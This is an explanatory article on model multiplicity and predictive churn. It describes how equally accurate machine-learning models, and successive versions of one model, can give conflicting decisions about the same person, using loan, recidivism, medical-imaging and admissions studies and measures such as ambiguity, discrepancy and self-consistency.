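# Arbitrary differences between equally accurate AI models and between model versions

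## Why equally accurate models can decide the same case differently

Machine-learning models trained for the same task can be equally accurate overall and still decide the same person's case differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose a bank has two models that predict whether a loan applicant will repay. It tests both on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows, and each model is right about 900 of them. If both models are wrong about the same 100 people, their predictions match for everyone. If they are wrong about entirely different people, their predictions differ for 200. If their errors overlap only by chance, both are wrong about roughly 10 people, and their predictions differ for about 180.

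Because the answer is yes or no, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, and because they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements. Suppose there are 200 disagreements, and half of each model's mistakes in these cases are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful acceptances. Then the first model refuses 100 people whom the second accepts, and 50 of those 100 would have repaid. Going by accuracy alone, the two models are equally likely to be right about any one of these applicants, so the bank has no reason to prefer either model. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) ask why applicants must live with the model that refused them when an equally viable one would have accepted them. They count two models as equally accurate if the difference is too small to matter in practice, such as 97.8989 versus 97.8990 percent.

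### How training leaves many models tied

A model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, into a prediction. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program repeatedly runs small batches of past cases through the formula, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer then measures accuracy on cases that were not used in training.

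Training involves several random choices. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and many neural networks (formulas built from layers of simple units) also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the units at each training step. The computer makes all these choices with a random number generator, and the training seed is the number that determines the generator's output. Training again with the same seed, data and program should produce the same model, but changing the seed produces a different one. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) lists the seed among a developer's arbitrary choices, separate from those made for a known effect or by convention.

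Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated these sources of chance. They trained neural networks in pools of 100, varying only the starting weights in one pool, only the order of the data in another and only the dropout in a third. In a fourth pool everything varied, as in ordinary training. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the networks that differed only in their starting weights averaged 86.7 percent accuracy at one common setting, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Despite their similar accuracy, these networks differed in their predictions for individual cases. Across the study's datasets, varying the starting weights often produced more disagreement than varying the data order or the dropout.

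Many different sets of weights can score the same partly because data lose information. Ganesh and colleagues describe this loss in two steps. First, a record simplifies the world. A loan file does not contain next year's illness or job loss, so two past applicants with identical files may have had different outcomes, and no rule that uses only the file can be right about both. Second, the number of records is finite. If a bank has seen very few people with a high income and almost no credit history, a rule that accepts them and a rule that refuses them will score nearly the same on the bank's data.

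A second reason is that models are trained for accuracy, an average that counts mistakes but ignores who is harmed by them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare this to having more unknowns than equations: if all we know is that two numbers add up to ten, many pairs fit. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many models with equally good test results. If the process responds only to test accuracy, its choice among these models is arbitrary. They ran experiments in medical imaging, language processing and health records, among other fields. In each field, choices as slight as the random seed changed how models behaved on specially designed inputs, while ordinary test accuracy stayed the same.

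Researchers emphasize different causes. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes ties in accuracy to noise, meaning outcomes that the recorded facts do not determine. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so developers use simpler ones, and a larger fraction of these look about equally good. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from old trouble tickets, no complex method beat a plain statistical formula. Rudin expects fewer ties in tasks such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the image determines the answer. But D'Amour and colleagues found underspecified models in image tasks too. They attribute this to training data that often lack the cases needed to distinguish a sound rule from a shortcut that happens to work on that data. Each explanation seems right for its own kind of problem,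 and lending is plainly a noisy one.

Improving accuracy eventually removes these disagreements, but it can increase them along the way. Two models that are each 99 percent accurate can disagree about at most 20 people in 1,000, and Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, provided that the outcomes are more predictable than a coin flip. To show how greater accuracy can increase disagreement before then, they compare a straight-line rule that is about 75 percent accurate with a flexible, winding one that reaches 92 percent. Two straight-line rules could in theory disagree about half of all cases, but they tend to make the same mistakes because they are so rigid. The flexible rule has far more places where a small change in training can shift its boundary from one side of a person to the other.

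### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave this phenomenon its best-known name, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. McCullagh and Nelder had already advised statisticians, in a 1989 textbook that Breiman quotes, to accept that data often support several models almost equally well. Breiman showed how common the effect is. An analyst looking for the best formula that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 candidates, and generally many of them come within 1 percent of the lowest error. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a model made of successive yes-or-no questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and got 32 distinct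 solutions with about equal error.

Breiman worried about explanation. If three formulas fit equally well but each implies that a different set of variables is important, a scientist who reports only one of them may draw conclusions that the data do not support. Later work considered the people affected by predictions. In 2020 Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced the term predictive multiplicity for equally good models that give conflicting predictions for the same individuals.

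By then researchers had also turned Breiman's loose "multitude" of models into a definition. The Rashomon set is the set of all models for a task whose accuracy lies within a chosen small margin of the best model's. In symbols, with ε for the margin, a model f belongs to the set if

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε.

If the best loan model is wrong about 10 percent of applicants and the bank sets ε at one percentage point, the set includes every model that makes at most 110 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The margin is a human judgment about which differences matter, and it depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes. The set also depends on which kinds of model the developer considers. Nobody can list the full set for neural networks, so researchers train many networks with different random seeds and keep those within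 the margin.

A large Rashomon set does not necessarily mean a lot of disagreement. Apicella and colleagues found that varying the starting weights tended to give smaller sets whose members disagreed more. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They found many similarly accurate models for the task, which agreed with one another considerably more than in the theoretical worst case. The 200 disagreements in the loan example are also a theoretical maximum, and finding out how close real models come to it requires measurement.

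### Two models, two versions, two answers

The two models in the loan example are available at the same time and assess the same applicant, and neither is based on newer information. Their inconsistency is called predictive multiplicity. It usually goes unnoticed because the bank deploys only one model, so the applicant never sees the other's decision. People can see it when two lenders use different models, or when someone trains the alternatives and compares them.

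Decisions can also differ between an old and a new version of a model, so the same person with the same file can get one decision in March and the opposite in June. Developers replace versions because they have fresh data, a better method or a fault to correct. Researchers call the share of predictions that change between versions predictive churn. Some reversals have a good reason, since the new version may have learned from evidence that the old one lacked. Others are just multiplicity, because a bank that retrained its model on the same data with a new random seed would reverse some decisions too.

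Reversals matter most to people who have acted on an earlier decision. AIhub's *Studying multiplicity* (2026), an interview with the researcher Prakhar Ganesh, gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant to raise their credit score. That takes months or years, and by then the model may have changed so that following the advice no longer gets them a loan.

Some models can also give different answers when asked the same question twice. A loan model with fixed weights gives the same file the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding effects, but language models normally choose each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most likely candidate. Answers can vary even at zero, mostly because of the load on the server, according to Thinking Machines'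 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the sum, which can be enough to change which word is most likely.

The effect can change verdicts as well as wording. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models as judges of other systems' answers. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the same material repeatedly, its flip rate was 13.9 percent at a temperature of 1 and 7.9 percent at zero. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent. This kind of inconsistency occurs within a single model at a single point in time, and anyone can detect it by asking the same question again.

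### What developers leave open

This bears on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers express their intentions through the data they train on, the objective they train for and, with language models, written principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's published principles, the Model Spec, as a way to make intended behavior explicit enough for the public to read and debate, and partly as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, deliberately leaving more to be decided case by case.

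Like an accuracy target, a set of principles can leave a case open. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One principle calls for accuracy, another for referral to experts, and a third for reducing the user's anxiety. All three are sensible, but each favors a different reply. During training, annotators (people or other models) mark which of two replies is better. When principles conflict or none applies, the annotator's own judgment decides. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion. A mark of "better" does not record the judgment behind it, so the model has to generalize from an unwritten pattern.

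In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models tasks that force a choice between two values, and found substantial divergence in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models often diverged from one another even though they all fall under the same Model Spec. But these models also differ in size and training data, so chance may not explain the divergence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a cleaner but much smaller test, in which the same further training of one small language model produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. This was the most extreme case in the experiment, but it shows that chance in training can determine what a model does when data, objective and principles do not.

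If the bank swaps its first model for the second, it will still make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, but they will affect different people. Some applicants who would repay will get loans that the first model would have denied them, while others who are just as creditworthy will lose loans that it would have given them. The bank has to use some model, and Black and colleagues report an argument from legal scholarship that nobody is entitled to one particular model over an equally accurate alternative. Yet nothing in a refused applicant's file explains why the bank should have used this model and not the other. When is that unfair to the applicant, and when is it harmless?

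## How much equally accurate models disagree

If a bank's two equally accurate models disagreed about one applicant in five, far more people would have grounds to complain than if they disagreed about one in 10,000. Researchers have measured disagreement on data about defendants, prisoners, patients and borrowers, and their results range from about 1 percent of cases to more than half. Part of that range comes from differences in the data and models, and the rest from differences in what the researchers counted.

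### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose a bank tests five models, A to E, on ten past applicants. The bank currently uses model A. Each model is wrong about two of the ten applicants, so all five are 80 percent accurate. They all make the right decision about applicants 6 to 10, and the table shows their decisions about applicants 1 to 5.

| Applicant | What happened | A (in use) | B | C | D | E | Self-consistency |
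|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | accept | 0.6 |
| 2 | repaid | refuse | accept | refuse | accept | accept | 0.4 |
| 3 | defaulted | refuse | accept | refuse | refuse | accept | 0.4 |
| 4 | repaid | accept | accept | accept | refuse | accept | 0.6 |
| 5 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | accept | 0.6 |

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines two measures that compare the model in use with the other models in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of individuals who would get a different prediction from at least one of those other models. For each of applicants 1 to 5, at least one other model disagrees with model A, so the ambiguity is 5 out of 10, or 50 percent. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one of the other models replaced the current one.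 Switching from A to B would change two decisions, switching to C none, switching to D two and switching to E four, so the discrepancy is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent.

In symbols, let f₀ be the model in use, f any model in the Rashomon set and n the number of individuals. The square bracket equals 1 if the two models disagree about person i and 0 if they agree:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over f of [f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

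discrepancy = max over f of (1/n) × Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy contain the same steps in a different order. When calculating ambiguity, we can pick a different conflicting model for each person, but for discrepancy we have to pick one competing model and count all its disagreements. Discrepancy can therefore never exceed ambiguity.

The third measure comes from Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024). Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn from the same training process agree on a given individual. If a developer trains B models, of which B₀ refuse the person and B₁ accept, the estimate is

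self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1)).

Two models refuse applicant 2 and three accept, which gives a self-consistency of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. Applicants 6 to 10 each have a self-consistency of 1, and the average for all ten is 0.76, so two models picked at random disagree on 24 percent of applicants on average. With many models, the lowest possible value is about 0.5, when they split evenly. With only five it can be a little lower, because no model is paired with itself. A value of 0.7 means that roughly 82 models in 100 give one answer and 18 give the other.

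Ambiguity and discrepancy describe the worst case because each takes a maximum, so a single unusual model can change them greatly. Removing model E from the table lowers ambiguity from 50 to 30 percent and discrepancy from 40 to 20 percent. Adding models never lowers either measure. Self-consistency describes the typical case because it averages over all pairs of models, so one unusual model among a hundred hardly affects it.

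Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, trained a language model 40 times to predict from rows of a table, changing only the random seed. With 512 training examples from a German credit dataset, at least two versions gave contradictory predictions for about 23 percent of people. The discrepancy was 12 percent, and the average pair of versions disagreed on about 7 percent of people.

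Ambiguity is the relevant measure for a refused applicant who wants to know whether any equally good model would have accepted them. Self-consistency is the better guide if they want to know how much their refusal depended on luck in training. A bank about to replace its model can use discrepancy to see how many decisions might change at most.

### Predicting crime

Marx and colleagues first measured this disagreement on eight datasets about people in the American criminal justice system, ranging from 5,380 to 114,522 people. They predicted new arrests or failures to appear in court with simple scoring rules, which add or subtract points for facts such as age and earlier offenses. For each person, they searched for the most accurate rule that made the opposite prediction from the best rule for that person. If that rule's error rate was within one percentage point of the best rule's, the person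 counted towards ambiguity. They also searched for the rule within this margin that disagreed with the best rule most often.

Between 4 and 53 percent of individuals had conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. One of the eight datasets came from records that the news organization ProPublica collected in 2016 to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. On that dataset, the ambiguity was 44 percent and the discrepancy 17 percent. When Marx and colleagues replaced their search with 1,100 rules trained in a standard statistics package, varying only its settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. So a developer who retrains a model a few times and sees little conflict has not shown that few people are affected.

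These rules were also poor predictors. The best one on the ProPublica data was wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin flip. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the margin, which here allows a discrepancy of up to 66 percent. The actual discrepancy was 17 percent, so switching to one slightly less accurate rule would still have changed about one prediction in six.

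In a related dataset about arrests for violent crime, African-Americans were about twice as likely as Caucasians to have conflicting predictions. The choice of rule within the margin could change the prediction for 72.9 percent of African-Americans and 37.2 percent of Caucasians.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often retraining would change a prediction. They drew 101 random samples from the same training records, allowing a record to appear more than once in a sample, and trained a model on each. The models described here were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which means the prediction they got from any one model was about as arbitrary as a coin toss.

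Models agreed much more on Old Adult, a benchmark in which they use American census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Most people in the dataset had a self-consistency above 0.9. The models were also more accurate, with an error rate of 17.3 percent compared with 36.6 percent on COMPAS. Predictions were less consistent for men than for women, and the models were wrong about men more than twice as often.

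On COMPAS, by contrast, self-consistency was practically the same for white and non-white people. Marx and colleagues did find a racial gap, but it concerned violent crime specifically, and they used different models and measures. The most contrary model that a search can find may change more predictions for one group than for another, even if typical models disagree equally often about both.

The method of Cooper and colleagues measures more than the effect of chance in training. A random sample with repeats leaves out more than a third of the records on average, so the 101 models learned from noticeably different data. The researchers also did not limit the comparison to models within a fixed accuracy margin. Their figures show how much a prediction depends on which records a developer happens to have, which is a real source of arbitrariness, but they probably overstate the effect of changing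 only the seed. The individual models also had very different error rates for different demographic groups, so a researcher who trains only a few models can find unfairness between groups, or miss it, by chance.

### The worst case and the usual case

In theory, a set of equally accurate models can disagree about every person. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove this by having each model make its errors on different people. For example, if ten models each misjudge a different 100 of 1,000 applicants, with no overlap, then exactly one model misjudges each applicant and the other nine judge them correctly. Whichever model a bank uses, at least one other disagrees with it about each applicant.

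A set of m models, each with error rate e, can have an ambiguity of m × e, up to 100 percent. It can reach 100 percent once m is at least 1/e. At an error rate of 15 percent, 1/e is about 6.7, so seven models are enough.

All the models can meet a common standard of fairness, equal accuracy between groups. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants live in cities and 300 in the countryside. If each batch contains 70 from the cities and 30 from the countryside, every model is 90 percent accurate for both groups. Requiring equal accuracy between groups therefore does not limit ambiguity.

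But predictions can be fairly consistent even when ambiguity is 100 percent. Each applicant in this example has a self-consistency of 0.8, and nine of the ten models are right about each of them. The proof also allows any rule, including rules that nobody would get by training on data, so we can't infer from it how close trained models come to the limit.

Long and colleagues found that attempts to make models fairer can increase disagreement between them. They trained ten models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and the models mostly agreed. They then adjusted each model to reduce differences in error rates between groups. Predictions remained consistent for roughly half the students, but for 20 percent they became comparable to a coin flip. This can happen because a fairness requirement may rule out the best model and leave two equally good replacements that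 classify some cases differently. Not every method had this effect. On Brazilian exam data, models adjusted with one method still agreed on 90 percent of cases.

To see how close real models come to the worst case, Singh and Castillo first worked out the lowest average self-consistency that a set of models can have, given how often the models are wrong. Let K be the number of models and μ the average number of models that are wrong about a person, which is K times the average error rate. Let δ be the fractional part of μ. Their Proposition 1 is

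average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

The last bracket is the number of pairs of models. If r models are wrong about someone, each disagrees with the K − r models that are right, which makes r × (K − r) disagreeing pairs. The total is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the population. The δ term is needed because the number of models that are wrong about each person must be a whole number. In the bank's table, K is 5, μ is 1 and δ is 0, so the minimum is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The actual average is 0.76, mainly because four of the models make the same mistake about applicant 1.

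Singh and Castillo then built scoring rules from the records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. They collected 78 rules whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best they had found, and compared their predictions for inmates released in 2019. Two rules picked at random agreed 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the inmates. For comparison, if 78 rules were each wrong about 35 percent of the time, roughly the error rate of the study's basic scoring rules on these inmates, the formula would allow average agreement between pairs of rules to be as low as 54 percent. The rules gave quite different weights to the facts about an inmate but largely made the same mistakes. Where they disagreed, the inmate's score was usually close to the cutoff between the two predictions.

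The design of the rules may have contributed to their agreement. Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower an inmate's risk score and that progress in rehabilitation never raise it. They also selected rules with similar error rates across groups. Both conditions exclude some models that the earlier studies would have counted. Singh and Castillo also did not search for a contradicting rule for each inmate, as Marx and colleagues did. At least one of the 78 rules disagreed with the others about roughly 30 percent of inmates, so the true ambiguity is at least that high, well within the range Marx and colleagues reported. The result is reassuring about the typical case, but the worst case for these inmates could still be severe.

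### Accuracy and model size

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 networks for each combination of image type and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer. The 50 networks of one design were unanimous on all but 1.2 percent of blood-cell images, while those of another design disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images. The blood-cell networks were about 99 percent accurate. The ultrasound networks learned from only 546 images and were wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

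Lockfisch and colleagues treated networks as equally good when their accuracy did not differ significantly in a statistical test. The ultrasound test set contained only 156 images, so networks could differ considerably in measured accuracy and still count as equally good. Some of the disagreement on ultrasound may therefore come from worse networks that the hospital had too little data to identify.

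Two independently trained neural networks tend to disagree about as often as each one is wrong, provided that their combined confidence matches how often they are right. The bank with two 90 percent accurate models would then expect about 100 disagreements per 1,000 applicants, well below the 180 it would expect if the models made their errors independently. Other kinds of model can disagree even less relative to their error rate. The Catalan scoring rules disagreed about 9 percent of the time, although they were wrong about a third of the time.

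Black and colleagues argued that greater flexibility can increase disagreement. To test this, Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network with 5.3 million weights to a version with 19.5 million. They trained 50 of each for every type of image. The last column of the table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in unanimous images |
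|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

Agreement rose where the larger network was clearly more accurate and barely changed elsewhere. This is consistent with the findings of Black and colleagues, because their comparison started from a rigid rule, while both of these networks are already very flexible. The result suggests that replacing an already large network with a bigger one is unlikely to increase disagreement. Individual patients can still be affected. Overall agreement on the abdominal CT images changed very little, but 5.4 percent of the images switched between unanimous and disputed.

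### Finding unstable predictions without retraining

Measuring self-consistency takes many trained models, and large models are expensive to train. Several methods need only one model to estimate how likely a prediction is to change. The simplest uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another applies dropout to the finished model and checks whether the answer changes. A third adjusts the weights to push the prediction as far as possible while keeping the model's overall accuracy.

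Hamman and colleagues propose to alter the input instead. A language model converts each record into a list of numbers, and their method makes 30 slightly changed copies of this list and runs them through the model. It then calculates

stability = average confidence on the copies − average difference from the original confidence.

Suppose the model is 90 percent confident about an applicant. If the copies' confidence averages 88 percent and differs from the original's by an average of 3 points, the stability is 0.85. If half of the copies are 90 percent confident and the other half are 30 percent confident, the average is 60 percent and the average difference is 30 points, so the stability is 0.3.

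To check the method, Hamman and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model on census data and measured how often pairs of them disagreed about each person. They then ranked people by this disagreement and compared the result with each method's ranking, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Their stability score reached 0.96, dropout 0.78, adjusting the weights 0.71 and plain confidence 0.61. Computing the score took about 24 minutes, including training one model, while training and running all 100 took more than nine hours. But in a similar test on German credit data, the score did slightly worse than plain confidence.

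On about 100,000 hospital records, 20 percent of predictions were confident but had a low stability score. If the score is right, a hospital that trusted every confident prediction would often rely on predictions that could reverse if the model were retrained. But Hamman and colleagues trained only one model on these records, because training 40 would have taken more than five days, so they did not confirm that these predictions would change.

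Developers can detect unstable predictions better with a few models than with one. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* combines the two approaches by averaging the predictions of several models and testing each model on slightly altered inputs. In its experiments, fairly small sets of models flagged nearly the same cases for human review as a much larger sample from the Rashomon set. Such methods detect instability rather than error. Lockfisch and colleagues found X-ray images that all their networks misread in the same way, so comparing those networks would not reveal the mistake.

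Developers can also anticipate disagreement before training any models. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, compare versions of a dataset that differ in only a few records, for example because the developer filled in missing values in different ways. They hold fixed the maximum error rate for a model to count as good. If one version of the data makes two classes of people harder to tell apart, fewer models meet this standard, and those that do can disagree less. They prove this, under certain assumptions, for datasets that differ in a single record, and their experiments support it for larger differences. In one income-prediction task, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14 to 24 percent, depending on how missing values were filled in.

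This appears to contradict Rudin's view that noisy tasks have more equally accurate models, but the two claims use different accuracy standards. Comparisons between tasks usually set each task's standard relative to the best model available, so a harder task does not reduce the number of models that qualify.

### Whether disagreement reaches the final decision

Many institutions use a model's score only to advise the person who makes the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether the choice of model still matters in that case. They ran a randomized experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions season, covering 19,545 applications. The university had stopped requiring standardized tests and wanted a score to help staff decide which applications to look at first.

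Lee and colleagues trained two models to predict admission from past decisions, one using the previous year's applicants and the other using the previous two years'. The models ranked applicants about equally well. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73.2 percent of applicants, or 14,305 people. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

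Researchers could not ethically show officers some applicants' scores from a model they knew was worse, but here neither model was known to be inferior. If scores sway officers, applicants whose displayed score was the higher of the two should have been admitted more often.

Among the applicants whose scores differed, a slightly larger share got in when officers saw the higher score (about 4.4 percent) than when they saw the lower one (about 4.0 percent). The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores. In one group whose scores differed by three points, applicants did significantly worse when officers saw the higher score, which suggests that the variation between groups was mostly noise.

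Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. The data rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point, which remains possible, would change an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

It also does not show why the influence was small. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but ignored modest differences. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Lee and colleagues cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia in which scores did influence decisions. Judges there gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, although they often showed leniency to young defendants. If a lender automatically follows a model's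 decisions, then whenever two models disagree about an applicant, the choice of model determines whether that person gets the loan.

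## What changes when a model is updated

Suppose a bank's loan model predicts correctly for 900 of 1,000 past applicants, and the bank replaces it with a new version that predicts correctly for 920. The two versions' predictions differ for 80 of the applicants.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
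| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 50 old mistakes and causes 30 negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The new version therefore gets 20 more cases right overall. Predictive churn, the share of predictions that change between versions, is 80 out of 1,000, or 8 percent.

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined churn and called changes that cancel each other out unnecessary. By that standard, the bank's 30 negative flips and the 30 corrections that offset them are unnecessary, which makes 60 of the 80 changes.

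### How much churn an accuracy gain allows

Let w be the share of cases that the update corrects and l the share that it flips negatively. If the answer is yes or no, every changed prediction is one or the other, so

churn = w + l

old error rate − new error rate = w − l.

Combining the two lines gives churn = (old error rate − new error rate) + 2l. Churn is lowest when there are no negative flips, and it then equals the difference between the error rates, which is 2 percent for the bank. It is highest when every mistake of the new version is a negative flip. The new version makes 80 mistakes, so l can be at most 8 percent and churn at most 2 + 16 = 18 percent, the sum of the two error rates. In general,

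|old error rate − new error rate| ≤ churn ≤ old error rate + new error rate.

An improvement from 900 to 920 correct answers can therefore involve anywhere from zero to 80 negative flips. When there are more than two possible answers, the two versions can give different wrong answers, which adds to churn without being a correction or a negative flip, but the limits still hold.

High churn also makes it harder to tell whether a new version is better. Cormier and colleagues treat each changed prediction as a coin toss that the new version wins or loses, and calculate how many wins would be unlikely by luck. The bank's 50 wins in 80 changes are convincing. If churn were at its maximum, the same gain of 20 would come from 100 wins in 180 changes, which could too easily be chance.

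Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides them by all cases, which gives the bank a rate of 3 percent. Others divide them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 30 out of 900, or 3.3 percent. The two rates are close when the old version was accurate, but the second can be several times the first when the old version was usually wrong.

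### Changes with and without a reason

A bank can have several reasons to reverse a decision. It may have newer records of who repaid. It may have changed what the model predicts, for example from default within one year to default within two. It may also have started refusing loans at a lower level of risk, which reverses decisions even if the model stays the same. Adding new kinds of answer, such as offering some applicants a smaller loan, has a similar effect. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) considers negative flips most likely in updates that add categories.

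Retraining on the same data gives the bank no such reason. Yan and colleagues measured its effect by training the same small network twice on a large collection of labeled photographs. The two versions misclassified 30.24 and 30.29 percent of the test images, yet replacing one with the other caused negative flips on 6.44 percent, or about one image in 16. That is less than a third of the rate expected if the two versions had made their mistakes independently.

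Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) traced this kind of churn to its sources in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They trained networks to sort small photographs with about 92 percent accuracy and found about 8 percent churn between training runs. Giving every run the same starting weights lowered churn to just under 6 percent. When they also fixed the order of the data, churn fell to zero on ordinary processors but only to 3.7 percent on graphics processors, which developers use for most large training runs. Graphics processors can produce slightly different rounding errors from one run to the next, and the weights of two otherwise identical runs diverged within 100 steps. A developer who keeps the training seed fixed may therefore still get a different model.

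Retraining on new data can also change predictions without good reason. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets, resampling the records each time as Cooper and colleagues had done. Between two versions, accuracy moved by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0 to 21.8 percent of predictions changed, even though neither sample was newer or better than the other. A real update should change fewer predictions, because it usually keeps most of its old data, whereas two of these samples share only about 40 percent of the records.

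Language models show a similar pattern. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found negative flips across a standard set of language-understanding tasks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) studied tasks whose output is a structure, such as a parsed sentence. Changing only the seed caused negative flips in at least 1.55 percent of cases. Moving to a newer pretrained language model caused more negative flips than adding training data did. In the worst updates, about three in ten of the new version's errors were cases the old version had got right.

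A developer could use retraining to find out why a particular decision changed. Suppose the bank trains 20 models on its old data and 20 on its new data, using different random seeds. If 19 of the old models accept an applicant and 18 of the new ones refuse, the reversal is due to the new data. If 11 of the old models and 9 of the new ones accept, the decision depended largely on the seed both before and after the update.

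### Predicting churn from the Rashomon set

Before the next version of a model exists, a bank usually wants to know how many decisions the update will reverse. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating the models that perform about as well as the current one, known as its Rashomon set, as possible successors. If these models already disagree about someone, an update may well reverse the decision about that person.

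They prove that churn between the best model and any other model in its Rashomon set is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the margin ε. Marx and colleagues found the same limit for discrepancy, which is the churn from switching to the model in the set whose predictions differ most from the best model's.

A further theorem covers updates in which the data change as well. It concerns smooth churn, a variant that also counts partial changes in how confident a model is in the right answer. For any model from the old Rashomon set and any model from the new one,

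expected smooth churn ≤ β√(πn)/γ + 2ε.

Here n is the number of training records, β is the most that replacing one record can change any score, and γ is the score at which a prediction counts as fully confident. For many standard methods, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the first term halves when n quadruples.

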